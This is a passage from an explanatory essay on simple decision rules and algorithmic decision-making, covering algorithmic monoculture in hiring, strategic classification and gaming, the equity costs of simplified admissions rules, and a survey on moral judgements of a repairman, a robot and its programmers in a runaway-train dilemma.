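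The damage may be slight, though. In one of their examples, with three firms and four candidates whose quality lies between 0 and 1, the average quality of a hire is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss is about 4 per cent, and under some assumptions about ranking errors there is no loss. A much better algorithm would also remove the problem. If the one in the table spotted the outstanding candidate 90 per cent of the time, the firms would be right to share it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

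These calculations assume that conditions stay normal. If the world changes so that a rule stops working, every copy of it fails at once. An engineer can also correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with a habit that thousands of people share, but someone has to notice the mistake first. Sharing a complicated model carries the same risk. Simple rules add another risk, because designers working separately from the same few well-known cues may arrive at nearly the same rule.

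### When people know the rule

The Berlin group tested rules that judged the size of German cities from cues such as whether a city had a football club. The cities did not change these cues to look larger, but people do react to rules that affect them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that wants to admit pupils who will do well. Success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' home, but if the school used this cue, parents could buy books and leave them unread.

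They model this as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other player, Contestant, can then change his features at a cost, and does so if acceptance is worth more to him than the lowest cost of securing it. Jury wants to classify him correctly according to his original features.

Suppose children from homes with more than 100 books do well, a place at a school is worth £500 to every family, and a book costs £2. If the school asks for more than 100 books, a family with none can buy 101 for £202, so everyone gets in. If the school asks for 350 instead, a family with 101 books will buy 249 more for £498. A family with 100 would have to spend £500, the full value of the place, so it doesn't bother. The school now admits exactly the children it wanted, but many of their families have bought books that nobody reads.

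The school also has to know what books and places are worth to each family, since a rich family might pay far more than £500. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate a rule that is nearly the best when the costs have a fairly simple structure, as they do here. For costs in general, they proved that finding even a nearly best rule is intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the intractability result to finding rules that only have to be better than slight variations of themselves, under another standard assumption about what computers can solve quickly.

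A rule with few cues may be easier to game because there is less to change. If a lender's decision tree approves anyone with a savings account at the first question, an applicant without one only has to open an account. If the lender instead checks ten cues and requires six, an applicant who meets three must meet three more.

How easily people can game a rule depends more on how hard its cues are to change than on how many cues it has. A 19-year-old man can't change his age, so he meets the first condition of the three-question rule for predicting arrests whatever else he changes. If a weighted sum combined his age with 20 other cues, he could try to offset it by changing the easiest ones. A short rule can therefore be harder to game than a long one, though a rule based on age also leaves him no honest way to improve his result.

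Hardt and colleagues do not think secrecy solves the problem. Rules leak, and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions, which is presumably easier when the rule is short. A secret rule also loses the transparency that made simple rules attractive.

A better reply is that designers can choose cues that people can change only by really improving. If the school tests children's reading instead of counting their books, parents have a reason to teach their children to read. For this to work, the cue must be part of what the school wants or a cause of it, and high validity doesn't show that it is either. Founding a football club does not give a city more inhabitants, however valid a cue to city size the club is. A person can use take-the-best on cities knowing only which cues go with size, but a designer who wants to reward real improvement also has to know what causes what.

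People's heuristics can be gamed too, since a company can advertise its name until shoppers recognise it. But few people would study one magistrate's habits as carefully as they would study a published rule that decides thousands of cases.

### Who loses from simplification

A simple rule treats different people alike, and some of them lose by it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, consider a college that ranks its applicants, some of whom belong to a disadvantaged group. Two applicants with the same features are equally good, whichever group they belong to. But the better the features, the smaller the disadvantaged group's share of the people who have them. Write *f*(*x*) for the true quality of someone with features *x*, and *A*(*x*) and *D*(*x*) for the numbers of advantaged and disadvantaged applicants with those features. The condition is that

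if *f*(*x*) > *f*(*y*), then *A*(*x*)/*D*(*x*) > *A*(*y*)/*D*(*y*).

A simplified rule uses only some of the applicants' features. It puts applicants who match on those features in the same class and scores them all by the class's average quality. The college then fills its places from the highest-scoring class down. The rule's efficiency is the average quality of the people admitted, and its equity is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group. The theorem is that for every such rule there is a more complex rule that is at least as good on both measures for any number of places, and better on both for some number of places.

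The following numbers are invented. The college has 100 applicants from each group.

| Grades | Essay | Quality | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| good | poor | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| poor | good | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| poor | poor | 0 | 20 | 60 |

It has 40 places and draws lots among applicants with the same score. The next table compares four rules it might use.

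| Rule | Average quality | Share from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 8.50 | 25% |
| Disadvantaged applicants with good grades and essays first, then grades | 8.71 | 36% |
| Grades and group membership | 8.67 | 0% |
| Grades and essays for everyone | 10.00 | 20% |

The second rule beats the first on both measures, and by the theorem some rule must. The third illustrates another of their results. Once the college ignores essays, belonging to the advantaged group becomes a sign of a good essay. Even a college that cares only about quality then has a reason to discriminate, but it would have no such reason if it read the essays. Something similar may have happened when parts of the United States barred employers from asking about criminal records. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial disparities in employers' callbacks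 then increased significantly.

The last row shows that the theorem does not imply that complex rules are fairer in general. Reading everyone's essay selects the best students but fewer disadvantaged ones than the grades-only rule. The rule that improves both measures involves reading essays from only one group, which may be illegal, and an advantaged applicant with an excellent essay could reasonably complain.

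The theorem is compatible with the finding that simple rules sometimes predict best, because it assumes that the true quality of every kind of applicant is known. A real college has to estimate quality from past students. Very few of those may have been disadvantaged students with good grades and good essays, so the estimate for that group could be badly wrong. The theorem proves that a better rule exists, but not that anyone could find it from a small sample. A designer with few records may therefore be right to choose the simple rule, but it still harms disadvantaged students with excellent essays, who have no chance to show them. Ignoring those essays becomes harder to justify as records accumulate.

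The theorem covers decision trees and rules that drop cues, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether it extends to weighted sums, which include tallying. The theorem also requires that one group be worse off in a stronger sense than on average. In a case they construct where the disadvantage holds only on average, a simple rule can't be improved on both measures.

People simplify in the same way, and the theorem applies to them as well. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the process to stereotyping. But an admissions officer may judge by grades alone because there is no time to read 200 essays. A machine can read them all in minutes, so lack of time doesn't justify the same shortcut.

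### Judging a repairman, a robot and its engineers

A designer who solved all these problems would still have to decide whose behaviour the machine should match. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested whether people expect the same of a person, a machine and the machine's programmers. The 1,002 American adults in their August 2025 study read about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. All four will die unless someone diverts the train onto a side track, where it will kill another miner.

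Each participant read one of four versions. The decision-maker was a repairman, an advanced repair robot, the same robot described as programmed by the company's engineers, or the engineers as they programmed it. Participants said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether the repairman or robot should divert it (or the engineers should program the robot to do so).

| Who is judged | Diverting is permissible | Diverting is what should happen |
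|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programming mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the robot much like the repairman until they read about its engineers. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval by 9 to 10 percentage points, although the robot and the act were the same. More people then seemed to follow the rule against killing instead of counting lives. A language model sorted participants' written reasons, and the share of rule-based reasoning rose from 17.3 per cent for the robot to 26.7 per cent for the engineers.

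The evidence that people hold programmers to a stricter standard than other people is weaker. The engineers scored about eight points below the repairman on both questions, a difference that is borderline statistically significant (*p* = 0.050 and 0.058). On the question of what should happen, the difference between the repairman and the programmed robot could well be due to chance (*p* = 0.23).

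Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. People may accept a terrible choice in an emergency but object to making it a policy in advance. Or they may object to leaving such decisions to a machine at all, in which case no programmed answer would satisfy them.

A designer could copy judgements about what a person should do, what a robot should do, or what engineers should program. If she follows the majority, her choice among these makes no difference in this experiment, because most people favoured diverting the train in every version. But if only 55 per cent had approved of the repairman diverting it, a drop of eight points for the engineers would have produced a majority against.

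Judgements about engineers best fit the designer's situation, because she has time to think and her decision will apply to every copy of the machine. As Chen and Xie point out, people may also reject a machine's behaviour once they learn that someone deliberately programmed it. But a survey about engineers only measures opinion, and the designer needs to know whether the reasons behind that opinion are good.

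If people object to making a policy in advance, a contractualist can reply that the miners can discuss it before any accident. Suppose all five take turns on the side track and none knows where he will be when the brakes fail. Each has an 80 per cent chance of surviving if the robot diverts the train and 20 per cent if it doesn't, so all have a reason to agree to a policy of diverting it. But if the same man always works on the side track, he has a good reason to refuse.
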